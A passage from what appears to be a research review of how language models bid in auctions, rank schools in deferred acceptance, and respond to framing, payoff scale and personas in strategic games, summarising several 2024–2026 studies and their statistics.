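The largest proportional improvement came from a text about deferred acceptance. Zhu and colleagues set up markets with four students, A to D, and four schools, w to z, with one seat each. Each model received its own preference order in the prompt, so to report honestly it only had to copy the list. The prompt also gave the student's priority at each school and said that most applicants seemed to favour y, then x, w and z, though neither fact should affect the ranking.

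Suppose student C likes school y best and school w second. C has the lowest priority at y, which is also the most popular school, so C might be tempted to list w first as the safer choice. If A and B take x and z and D applies to w, C gets y by ranking the schools honestly. If C lists w first, C gets w instead, because C has priority over D there, and gives up a place at y that nobody else had asked for.

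The "rejection safety" text addresses this fear. It begins "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and explains that the ranking sets the order in which schools consider a student, not whether they do. With this text added, the ranking error fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Zhu and colleagues aimed for 50 markets per model, which would make 800 rankings and 4,800 pairs of schools in each condition. If they met that target, about 200 pairs were in the wrong order with the ordinary rules and about 10 with the added text. The corrected significance levels in the table above cover only the auctions, and Zhu and colleagues report no equivalent test for the rankings.

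The same models were also given a payoff tree for deferred acceptance. It traces what happens after each application, with a student rejected by their first choice applying to their second, and so on down the list. Unlike the auction version, it doesn't end by stating the lesson, and everything in it follows from the ordinary description. The error still fell from 4.2% to 1.7%, and it fell in every model: from 5.8% to 2.0% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, 7.6% to 2.8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.6% to 1.4% in Gemma 3 27B and 1.0% to 0.6% in GPT-4o. So a redescription can help without an explicit explanation, at least in matching, although the explanation helped more.

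The rejection safety text suits this small market better than many real ones. This market has a seat for every student, and every student ranks every school, so a rejected student still gets a place. Some cities let families list only a few schools. A student rejected by every school on a short list can end up without a place, and then "never eliminate" would be false. Honest ranking is no longer a dominant strategy under such a limit, and a model that trusted the text could do worse than one that ignored it.

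### Asking the model to work it out

Telling a model why honesty is safe had a very different effect from asking it to think about the same mechanism. Zhu and colleagues also tried a "one-step lookahead" text for deferred acceptance. Like the payoff tree, it describes a student applying to their second choice after their first choice rejects them. In this text, though, they then ask the model which school the student would propose to next, and "Does this affect how you should rank schools?"

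The correct answer to the lookahead question is no, but the average ranking error rose from 4.2% to 7.8% with this text, whereas the payoff tree had reduced it to 1.7%. Gemma 3 27B's error rose from 2.6% to 12.7% and GPT-4o's from 1.0% to 4.8%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the question gives a model something to strategise about without helping it reach the conclusion. The question may also imply that the answer is yes, since people seldom ask whether something matters when it doesn't. The comparison is flawed because the lookahead text added a question and also replaced the full description of the procedure with a shorter one.

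The auctions show a similar pattern. When a prompt asked what the other players were likely to do and whether this should affect the bid, the average distance from value rose from $3.16 to $3.93, and all four models got worse. Another prompt stated that every bidder was rational and knew the others were too, then asked whether there was a strategy "that all rational bidders would converge on". The distance fell from $3.16 to $2.13. That wording suggests that a single right answer exists, which is true in a second-price auction. Each change has a corrected p-value of 0.027, but neither passes the stricter check that treats each model as one observation. Still, the results suggest that these models responded to what a question implied as much as to the request to think.

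### Describing a sealed bid as a clock

People bid closer to their values when the rules describe a sealed bid as an exit price in a rising-price auction, and Shah and colleagues expected the same of language models. The average error, as a percentage of the average value, fell from 11.8% to 6.2% for GPT-4o, from 26.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 3 27B and from 8.1% to 7.1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but rose from 5.0% to 9.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini already bid close to its value and had little to gain. That would explain why Gemini didn't improve, but not why its error almost doubled. Claude's small gain is doubtful, since the share of its bids within 2% of value fell from 28% to 7%. Both of the clock descriptions that Zhu and colleagues tested also greatly helped Gemma and harmed Gemini.

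### The right answer to the wrong auction

Zhu and colleagues also gave the payoff safety text, the payoff tree and the clock descriptions to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models had almost no error to correct, and their bids did not change. The menu restatement, which had made no detectable difference to the older models, badly misled one of the newer ones.

| Model | Average distance from value with the ordinary rules | With the menu restatement |
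|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.00 | $8.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.12 | $2.24 |
| GPT-5 | No error to speak of | No change |
| GPT-5 mini | No error to speak of | No change |

Under the reworded rules, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by an average of $8.70, in auctions where the average value is $24.50. The older models missed by an average of $3.55 with the same wording. Sonnet 5's change is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005).

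The plans show the cause. In 145 of them, most written after the menu restatement, Sonnet 5 worked out the equilibrium of a first-price auction. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy. Sonnet 5 wrote that the strategy with n bidders is to bid (n − 1)/n of its value, which for three bidders is the two-thirds benchmark.

The derivation shows where the mistake enters. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to M and both rivals bid two thirds of theirs. A bid of b beats one rival if that rival's value is below 3b/2, which has a probability of 3b/(2M). It beats both with the square of that probability. In a first-price auction, a bidder with value v who wins with a bid of b earns v − b, so the average profit is

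(v − b) × (3b/(2M))²

The constant 3/(2M) does not affect which bid is best, so the bidder maximizes (v − b)b². Setting the derivative, 2vb − 3b², to zero gives b = 2v/3. As a check, when the value is 30, the expression equals 3,971 for a bid of 19, 4,000 for a bid of 20 and 3,969 for a bid of 21.

The term v − b does not belong in the formula for a second-price auction, because lowering b does not lower the price. A bidder with a value of 30 who bids 20 therefore loses every auction in which the highest rival bid is between 20 and 30, and pays no less in the auctions they still win.

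The size of the error also supports this account, and it is evidence independent of the written plans, which may not give the model's real reasons. A bid of two thirds of value is too low by one third of value. Values from 0 to 49 average 24.5, so the rule predicts an average deviation of −24.5/3, or about −$8.17. The average deviation for the 145 plans was −$8.81, which the rule would produce if the values in those auctions averaged about 26.4. That average is plausible for 145 random draws.

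Gemini 2.5 Flash's error is harder to explain. Only nine of its plans derived the equilibrium of a different auction, which is probably too few to raise its average by more than $2. It may have shaded its bids without a formal derivation, as the older models did.

The menu text removes the words "second-highest", which usually identify this kind of auction. A model that knows auction theory has two well-known results to choose from, and without that phrase Sonnet 5 usually chose the wrong one. The replacement phrase may have made this error more likely. In government contracting, "price to win" is a common term for the price a company should offer to beat its competitors, often in auctions where the winner is paid what it bid. No experiment has tested this explanation.

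The menu restatement also leaves out the sentence explaining that the winner's earnings rise by their value and fall by the price. A careful reader can infer this, since the text states that the winner pays the "price to win" and that the other players' bids determine this price. But the comparison still changes more than one phrase. Restoring "second-highest bid" in one version and the sentence on earnings in another would show which omission caused the failure.

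The result shows that a model can bid perfectly under one description and badly under another. Zhu and colleagues used only one menu text, so other descriptions of this type might not mislead Sonnet 5. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid correctly with both descriptions, so not all models of that generation share the weakness. All three companies have since released newer models, which this experiment did not include.

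### Does naive rewording matter after all?

The 2025 conclusion could hold for changes of currency and language without extending to every rewording. Replacing dollars with euros keeps the phrase "pays the second-highest bid", and so does a literal translation into Spanish. A model that identifies the auction by that phrase should bid the same way after either change. The menu restatement is no more complicated than a translation and leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it removes the phrase.

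The older models' stability is also less reassuring because some of them barely responded to the payment rule. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's bids in three sealed-bid auctions, including a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid.

| Auction | Best bid in theory with three bidders | GPT-4o's average bid |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 67% of value | 82% of value |
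| Second-price | 100% of value | 88% of value |
| Third-price | More than 100% of value | 88% of value |

GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 60% to 68% of cases under every rule. One of its second-price plans was "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win", which is reasonable in a first-price auction. A model that bids much the same whichever bid sets the price is unlikely to change its bids when the currency changes or when a rule it was not using is reworded. This would explain why the menu restatement had no detectable effect on the older models but a large one on Sonnet 5, which had been following the correct rule and so could get worse.

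Anyone who tested the menu restatement only on the four older models might have concluded that it was harmless. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues predicted that the most capable models would soon master second-price auctions, since the dominant strategy is "textbook material". By September they had found that such models bid almost perfectly when the rules used the textbook's words. Sonnet 5's failure suggests that textbook knowledge can be a weakness when a model doesn't recognise which part of it applies.

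Real auction rules often omit the textbook wording. Buyers on eBay enter a maximum bid, and the site bids for them only as much as it takes to stay ahead of the others. The winner pays roughly the second-highest maximum, as in a second-price auction. Shah and colleagues described eBay's rules to GPT-4o in a similar way, without the words "second-highest". A model that bids for its owner on such a site has to recognise the payment rule from a description of how the site works. Tests that keep the textbook wording cannot show whether it will.

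## Gain, loss and ownership frames

A description of an auction can present the same result as money gained, money lost or money taken from something the bidder already owns. These frames affect people because people judge an outcome against a reference point, usually what they already have, so that anything above it feels like a gain and anything below it like a loss. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) holds that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. The theory also holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, as *CogBias* (2026) notes in its review of biases that might carry over to language models. In the closely related endowment effect, people usually ask for more money to give up an object they own than they would pay to acquire it.

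### What loss aversion predicts for a bidder

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction weighs a loss λ times as much as an equal gain, where λ is greater than 1. The bidder has a private value of v, and the highest rival bid is h. The effect of loss aversion depends on what the bidder treats as a loss.

A bidder who subtracts the price from the value before judging the result sees a change of v − h from winning and no change from losing. Winning is better whenever h is below v, whatever the reference point and however large λ is, so the best bid is still v. An extra $49 at the start doesn't change this, because the bidder has it whether they win or lose.

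A bidder who judges the item and the payment separately counts the item as a gain of v and the payment h as a loss of λh. Winning then seems worthwhile only when h is below v/λ, so the bidder bids v/λ. Describing payments as coming "from your endowment" encourages this calculation.

A bidder may also think of the item as already theirs, so that missing it counts as a loss of λv, while the price counts as ordinary spending. This bidder wants to win whenever h is below λv, and so bids λv.

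| How the bidder counts | Bid | With v = 40 and λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Value minus price, judged as one result | v | 40 |
| Item as a gain, payment as a loss | v/λ | 32 |
| Missing the item as a loss, payment as ordinary spending | λv | 50 |

Loss aversion can therefore lower a bid, raise it or leave it unchanged. Only the first calculation maximises profit when the item's value is a sum of money, as it is in the experiments with language models.

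### Five frames in auctions and matching

Zhu and colleagues tested five frames on their four older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

- The gain frame presents every outcome as a gain from zero.
- The loss frame gives the bidder an initial sum equal to the highest possible value and describes outcomes as losses from it.
- The mixed frame splits each outcome into a part the bidder gains and a part the bidder loses.
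- The endowment frame gives the bidder an initial sum and deducts the payment from it.
- The buying-and-selling-price frame compares the price at which the bidder would sell the item with the price at which they would buy it.

| Text | Average signed deviation | Average distance from value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | −$2.67 | $3.13 |
| Gain | −$2.51 | $3.06 |
| Loss | −$3.44 | $3.73 |
| Mixed | – | $3.68 |
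| Endowment | −$3.40 | $4.00 |
| Buying and selling price | −$2.17 | $2.46 |

None of these effects on bids is statistically significant after correction for the twenty prompts that Zhu and colleagues tested. The corrected p-value was 0.10 for the endowment frame and 0.93 for both the loss and gain frames. The loss frame lowered the average bid by 77 cents and the endowment frame by 73 cents, each about 3% of the average value of $24.50.

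The experiment does not rule out a real effect of the endowment frame. The frame increased the average distance from value by 87 cents, slightly more than the prompt that asked what the other players were likely to do, and that prompt's effect survived correction. Zhu and colleagues remark that a naive use of loss aversion would predict the opposite of extra underbidding. That is true for a bidder who fears missing the item, but a bidder who counts the payment as a loss should underbid.

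Under the mixed frame, the share of the models' plans that used words about risk rose from 32.1% to 45.2%, but the bids did not detectably change.

In deferred acceptance, most of the frames made the rankings less accurate. The ranking error rose from 4.2% with the ordinary rules to about 12.6% with the buying-and-selling-price frame. A ranking of four schools contains six pairs, so wrong pairs rose from about one to about three in every four rankings. The higher figure averages only the models that produced usable data, and Zhu and colleagues describe the matching results as noisy and report no significance test for them. School seats have no price, so the frame may have confused the models by bringing up a trade that the procedure does not allow. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same frame had the most accurate bids of the five and the least accurate rankings.

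Zhu and colleagues report no results with these frames for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models bid almost perfectly under the ordinary rules, but the frames might still change their bids, since the menu restatement misled Sonnet 5.

### Do the frames leave payoffs alone?

The mixed frame changes only the description, by listing the value and the price separately. The buying-and-selling-price frame also leaves the payoffs unchanged. If winning an item adds $40 to a bidder's earnings, $40 is both the most they should pay for it and the least they should accept.

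The gain frame, however, falsely tells the bidder "you cannot lose money", when a bidder who bids above their value can. If the auctioneer did forgive losses, every bid at or above value would be equally good. This claim could therefore raise bids by making overbidding seem safe, even if describing outcomes as gains had no effect.

The loss and endowment frames add money, so they do not strictly preserve payoffs. In a second-price auction, the extra money does not change the best bid, because the bidder keeps it whatever they bid. In a first-price auction it might matter, since a richer bidder may be less cautious and so bid lower. An initial sum below the item's value could also look like a spending limit, which would be a real reason to bid less, but the sum in the loss frame is too large to look like one.

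A cleaner test would give every bidder the same $49 and change only the wording. A bidder who values the item at $40 and wins it for $35 could read either that they finish with $54, or that they gain an item worth $40 and lose $35 of their money.

### One vote, two descriptions

Framing had a much larger effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which gave a voting problem to 82 models from 11 families. Each model read one of two texts and chose between options A and B.

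The first text is addressed to the individual. In it, every living human must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B.

The second text describes the group. If more than 50% of people choose A, those who chose B die. If more than 50% choose B, everyone survives.

Both texts add that the results will be announced and ask what the model would choose if it were a living person. Each text received 1,640 answers, and option B made up 4.3% of the answers to the first and 68.8% of the answers to the second. Excluding refusals and other unusable answers, the shares are 4.5% and 76.5%.

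Wang and Zhang treat the texts as logically equivalent, which is very nearly right, but each text leaves something for the reader to infer.

| Case | Individual text | Group text |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You survive (stated) | You survive (only implied if A has the majority) |
| You choose B, and under half do | You die (stated) | You die (stated) |
| You choose B, and over half do | You survive (implied) | You survive (stated) |
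| You choose B, and exactly half do | You survive (implied) | No rule |

The missing guarantee matters more than the missing rule for a tie, which is very unlikely in a vote of billions. The individual text opens with a guarantee that anyone who picks A will survive. The group text never states this directly, and it mentions survival only for the case where B wins. A hurried reader could easily conclude that B is the way to stay alive.

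For a voter who cares only about their own survival, A is never worse than B under either text. If everyone chose A, nobody would die. The reason to choose B is to protect other people who might choose it, and whether that is sensible depends on how many such people there are. The group text draws attention to them, so it may change the voter's goal as well as their understanding of the rules.

The texts also differ in smaller ways. Only the first says that all living humans are voting and must choose, and it uses "you" when explaining the consequences. Wang and Zhang used one wording of each text and never swapped the letters, so their experiment cannot show which difference mattered. They suggest that models are more susceptible to framing when they cannot communicate, but they had no comparison group of models that could.

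All eleven families chose B more often under the group text, but the size of the shift varied widely. The three Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, the seven Llama models from 0% to 85%, and the eighteen GPT models from 9% to 71%. The three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. Each model answered each text twenty times at a temperature of 0.1, so many of the answers were probably nearly identical, and the 82 models are better evidence of a broad effect than the 3,280 answers.

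Answers with visible reasoning differed much less between the texts. B's share rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in those answers, and from 5.4% to 81.1% in the rest. This gap may partly reflect which models produced visible reasoning, but we would also expect it if many models had missed an inference that takes only a little thought.

### Familiar names in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. Defecting shortens a player's sentence whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game repeats, cooperating early can benefit a player because it encourages the other to cooperate too.

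Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the names of the two actions without changing the game, so that "defect" became the move that gave both players one year if both chose it. A player who looked only at the consequences would swap answers too, so one who never chose "defect" before the swap would always choose it afterward. The table shows how often two models from 2024 chose "defect" in the first round, before and after the swap, with 20 runs per figure.

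| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answer only | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Omits the game's name | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Calls the actions X and Y | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", even when the labels were swapped so that the word meant the selfish move. In the swapped game, their written reasoning mentioned tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that starts by cooperating. With the neutral letters, both models mostly followed the payoffs. The neutral text also replaced prisoners with players and years in prison with dollars, so the action names may not explain the whole difference.

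Reasoning helped GPT-4o with the neutral letters but seems to have hurt it when the actions kept their names. Ong found that GPT-4o recognised the prisoner's dilemma even when it wasn't named, and then filled in part of the usual payoffs from memory. Claude Sonnet 5 made a similar mistake with the menu restatement. It mistook the auction for a different one and correctly worked out the best bid for that one.

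In *Homo-Silicus*, an earlier study of one-shot games, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) found that sensitivity to wording varied by model. One text used an ownership frame, in which each player could keep a sum of money or send it to the other player, who would receive double. A second text presented the same choice more abstractly, as strategies A and B. The abstract wording slightly lowered cooperation in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, while GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the change. Both texts included the full payoff table because the models had miscalculated the payoffs in earlier trials.

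### The size of the numbers

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of payoff scale in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They had five recent models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, and multiplied the basic penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. If the penalties are just points, this only changes the units, so game theory predicts no effect.

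Cooperation changed with the scale in every model. Across the ten scales, the cooperation rate ranged from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 40% to 49% for Qwen3 235B, 68% to 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 44% to 68% for GPT-5.4 Nano, and 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20. Grok mostly defected at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. The largest changes occurred when the penalties were fractions, so the cause may be the decimals rather than the low stakes.

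The prediction of no effect assumes that players care only about points. But the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, and a player who reads the penalties as years in prison could reasonably treat 0.1 and 10,000 differently. The size of the effect also varied with the language of the prompt. However, the Arabic and Chinese versions included an instruction to maximise a reward while listing penalties, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of that contradiction.

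### Why bids may move less

A loss frame changed the older models' bids by about 3% of the average value, while a new description of a vote moved most answers from one option to the other. These figures have different units and come from different models, so they don't measure how much more sensitive votes are to framing than bids are. The explanations that follow are conjectures, because none of the experiments compared these explanations.

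Frames may matter most when the prompt leaves the goal open, because the wording may then determine what the model tries to achieve. The auction prompt defines how the bidder's earnings rise and fall, but the voting prompt leaves open whose survival counts, and a prisoner's dilemma leaves open how much to care about the other player.

Choices between equally good options fit this explanation. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, models chose between a certain option that saved a third of what was at risk and a gamble that would save all or nothing. In half the scenarios, the gamble saved the same amount on average. The share of safe choices was 27 percentage points lower under loss wording than under gain wording for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 points lower for Llama 4 Maverick, with the other four models in between. GPT-4o, one of the four models in the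 auctions, made the safe choice 100% of the time under gain wording and 59% under loss wording. By contrast, the four models in Mohammadi's study reliably chose a flight that was clearly better.

But a clear goal helps only a model that can work out how to reach it, and the older models mostly couldn't. Their bids may have been steady only because they tended to bid below value whatever the wording, as GPT-4o did under all three payment rules. In more than half of the second-price plans that Zhu and colleagues collected (7,469 of 14,073), the model stated that it intended to bid below value.

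The form of the answer may matter too, because a bid can move by a few cents but a vote must be A or B. A low temperature widens this difference. The log-odds of a one-letter answer are divided by the temperature, so at a low temperature a model chooses a slightly preferred answer much more often. A model that would choose B 43% of the time at a temperature of 1 chooses it about 6% of the time at 0.1, while 57% becomes about 94%. A modest change in preference could therefore look like a complete reversal in Wang and Zhang's results.

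Explicit reasoning might reduce framing effects in all these tasks. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found that reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were highly sensitive. Its measure of consistency compares the share choosing an option among gains with the share rejecting it among losses. This makes sense if the loss problems reverse the sign of every payoff, since the better of two gains becomes the worse of two losses. But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes rather than two descriptions of the same outcome. Someone who always takes the sure gain and always gambles on losses would get a perfect score, although this is the pattern that prospect theory describes. The result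 shows that the reasoning models chose by average payoff in both cases, which is weaker evidence that they would ignore a frame.

Rewriting the problem before choosing is a more direct remedy. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, describing the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the category of advice in 32.4% of cases across seven models. Most of those changes involved an uncertain answer rather than a reversal. Putting every probability into one standard form first, as Kahneman and Tversky had proposed for people, substantially reduced the effect. In a second-price auction, the equivalent step would be to reduce any description to the bidder's value, the rule for winning and the price.

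## Personas and instructions from the model's owner

The best bid in an auction depends on what the model's owner wants, as well as on the bidder's value, the rule for winning and the price. Owners usually state what they want in the prompt, often through a persona, but only some personas should change the model's decision. In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A model instructed to be generous should give more, because generosity is a preference about who ends up with the money. Caution is also a preference, but it gives a bidder no reason to bid above or below its value in a second-price auction with private values.

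Attitude to risk makes a good test case because theory gives the exact effect of caution in each type of auction.

### How caution changes the best bid

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which gives the value that person places on a sum of money. A common choice is x^r, where x is the profit. A bidder with r = 1 cares only about average profit. If r is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the last, so the bidder prefers a sure $5 to a coin toss for $0 or $10. If r is above 1, the bidder prefers the toss.

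Suppose three bidders with the same r take part in a first-price auction, with values spread evenly from zero. If both rivals bid a fixed fraction of their values, the chance that a bid of b wins is proportional to b², as it was for bidders who care only about average profit. Winning is worth (v − b)^r and losing is worth nothing, so the bidder maximises

(v − b)^r × b²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(v − b) = rb, and therefore

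b = 2v/(2 + r)

If all three bidders follow this formula, none can do better by bidding differently. With r = 1 it gives the two-thirds benchmark, and as r falls towards zero the bid rises towards v. A cautious bidder gives up some profit to reduce the chance of ending up with nothing.

In the second-price auction, the best bid is still v regardless of r, because no other bid can earn more, whatever the rivals do.

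Zhu and colleagues gave their four older models risk personas defined by a coin toss that pays $0 or $10. The risk-averse persona would pay only $4 for the toss, the risk-neutral one $5 and the risk-seeking one $6. If we assume that each persona values the toss as much as receiving its price for certain, we can solve for r in the utility function x^r. For the risk-averse persona, 4^r = ½ × 10^r, which gives r ≈ 0.76.

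| Persona | Price for the coin toss | r | Best first-price bid at a value of 30 | Best second-price bid at a value of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | $4 | 0.76 | 21.8 | 30 |
| Risk-neutral | $5 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Risk-seeking | $6 | 1.36 | 17.9 | 30 |

A model that understood both sets of rules would therefore bid about 9% more with the risk-averse persona than with the neutral one in the first-price auction, and would bid the same with both personas in the second-price auction.

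### What the risk personas did

In the second-price auction, the risk-averse persona moved the average bid from $2.67 below value to $4.71 below. The average absolute deviation rose from $3.20 to $4.71. These two figures match under the persona, so the models must have rarely, if ever, bid above value. All four models bid further from value with the persona than without it. The effect had a corrected p-value of 0.027, but it was not significant in the stricter check that treats each model as a single observation.

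Bidding less is the wrong response in both types of auction. A model that mistook the auction for a first-price one, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the menu restatement, should have bid more when told to be cautious. Caution reduces what a person will pay for a gamble, and the models may have carried this over from the coin toss to an item whose value they already knew. They may also have copied the size of the discount. Paying $4 for a toss worth $5 on average is a 20% discount, and 20% of the average value of $24.50 is $4.90, close to the observed $4.71. This could easily be a coincidence, though. With the risk-neutral persona, copying would have meant bidding full value, but the models bid $1.82 below it on average.

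The risk-seeking persona moved Claude 3.5 Haiku's bids from 49 cents below value to $8.40 above it, a gap of about a third of the average value. Zhu and colleagues describe the other three models as less affected. Across all four models, the average absolute deviation hardly changed, from $3.20 to $3.49 (corrected p = 0.93).

That average combines two opposite changes. If each model made the same number of bids, Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for at least $2.10 of the $3.49, and the other three models average at most $1.85. Those three had bid an average of $3.39 below value under the ordinary rules, so the persona probably improved their bids by offsetting their tendency to bid too low. An owner who saw only this improvement might conclude that a bold persona helps a model understand the auction, and then find that it makes Claude 3.5 Haiku's bids worse.

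In deferred acceptance, the risk-averse persona raised the ranking error from 4.2% to about 18.8%, or slightly more than one wrong pair in each ranking. A model playing a cautious student may have used the priorities and popular schools in the prompt to pick a "safe" first choice, which can help under Boston's earlier procedure but never does under deferred acceptance. The other two personas raised the error by less. The risk-neutral persona doesn't call for caution, so part of the increase may come from mentioning gambles for money in a task that involves neither.

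Zhu and colleagues report no results with these personas for first-price auctions, or for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The full test has yet to be done. It would give the personas to a capable model in two auctions, one where they should change its bids and one where they should not.

### Roles that come with goals

A risk persona keeps the aim of making money, but a role such as "environmental activist" has its own aim, which may conflict with the payoffs in the prompt. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) built a game around this conflict in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*. An industrialist chooses whether to pollute or produce cleanly, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a group of citizens whether to buy green products or cheap ones. They choose at the same time, and their choices can combine into 16 outcomes.

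In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs made it an equilibrium for all four players to choose the green action. In the other 12, such as a debt crisis or a trade embargo, the equilibrium was for all four players to do the opposite, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the Tragedy of the Commons. They ran each scenario five times with each of four open-weight models, with and without personas, and with and without a payoff table. Here are the shares of runs that reached an equilibrium when the models could see the payoff table.

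| Model | Green scenarios, with personas | Green scenarios, without | Tragedy scenarios, with personas | Tragedy scenarios, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.6% | 16.6% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.6% | 52.7% | 0% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.2% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override incentives. The swing from 0% to 90% is large, but the persona was not the only thing that changed. The prompt without a persona told the model that it was a player in a strategic game who should choose based on the payoff information, and according to the appendix the models also received instructions to reason by Nash equilibrium. So the experiment compares an instruction to play a role with an instruction to follow the payoffs. We would expect those to produce different behaviour even in a perfectly competent model.

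The measure also exaggerates how far each player strayed from the payoffs. A run counts as a Tragedy equilibrium only if all four players make the payoff-maximising choice, so a single activist who campaigns rules it out. If each player followed the payoffs 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would do so in only 41% of runs. In one published example, Qwen2.5 7B played the industrialist with a persona and a payoff table, and it chose to pollute, which was the payoff-maximising choice.

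The campaigning activist may not have made a mistake either. Its persona began "You coordinate civil society pressure for ambitious climate action", which is a goal. The activist also had a table with a number for each outcome, and the prompt did not specify whether the goal or the numbers took priority. An owner who writes "you must have this item" next to a stated value creates the same ambiguity.

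In the green scenarios, the payoffs favoured the green actions too, yet Qwen2.5 32B reached the equilibrium in only 16.6% of runs without personas. This casts doubt on the idea that removing personas simply restores attention to payoffs, because a model that read the table correctly and expected the others to do the same should have done well in both kinds of scenario. Qwen may have taken "strategic game" as a cue to act selfishly, or it may have misread the table, which has 16 outcomes with four payoffs each.

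Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the personas. Across these versions, a scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model, and sometimes as many as five. Some versions were plain rewordings, such as "Business Leader" in place of "Industrialist". Another told the players that their primary objective was to maximise the number in the table and that the persona was only for style. This is more than a rewording, because it settles whether the persona or the table should guide their choices. Manoranjan and Gaikwad don't report how many different outcomes the same wording produces when repeated, so some of the variety may be due to chance. They tested only four models, all small by current standards.

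### Personalities with a fixed goal

A personality should not change the best strategy in a board game with one way to win. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) used PERIL, a world-conquest game similar to Risk in which every player had to occupy the whole map to win. They chose 50 personas that differed in traits such as strategic thinking and military experience. These included a geopolitical strategist who appears on television and a small child laughing at a street performer.

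Before the game, the language model set weights from 0 to 100 on rules of thumb, such as attacking whoever holds the most regions. A program, not the model, then drew moves at random according to the weights. In one version, the model set the weights directly from the persona. In the other, it answered a personality questionnaire in character, without seeing the rules of thumb, and a fixed formula turned the answers into weights. The players then played in tournaments of 1,225 two-player games.

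When GPT-4o set the weights directly, the correlation between a persona's rating for strategic thinking and its skill score was 0.08 in one tournament and 0.05 in the other. With the questionnaire, it was 0.49 and 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small mostly showed the same pattern, but Llama 3 8B showed it only weakly. Licato and colleagues take this as evidence that a persona alone may change the style of a model's text without changing its decisions much.

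Another result in the same paper complicates that reading. The final rankings of the players with direct weights correlated at 0.52 between the two tournaments, compared with 0.28 for the players with questionnaires. If the players with direct weights had all been equally strong, their two rankings should have been unrelated. They evidently differed in strength, but in ways that had little to do with their descriptions. For an owner, this is arguably worse than no effect, because the owner could not predict the change by reading the persona.

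*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 personas with obvious selfish or generous leanings in a game about trust. They included a forgiving psychology student, a profit-minded car salesman and an unemployed man in debt. Four open-weight models (Ministral 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and the newer Gemma 4 E4B) played each persona in European Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. In each of 15 rounds, the two players talked and then chose to split or steal. Both got 3 points if both split and 1 point if both stole. If only one stole, that player got 5 points and the other got none.

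Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one player exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The model mattered at least as much as the persona. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whereas the two Gemma models varied more. The altruistic and dutiful personas cooperated most reliably. The self-interested and "analytical" personas stole most often from a partner who split, but the analytical group had only two personas, a detached rationalist and a gambler.

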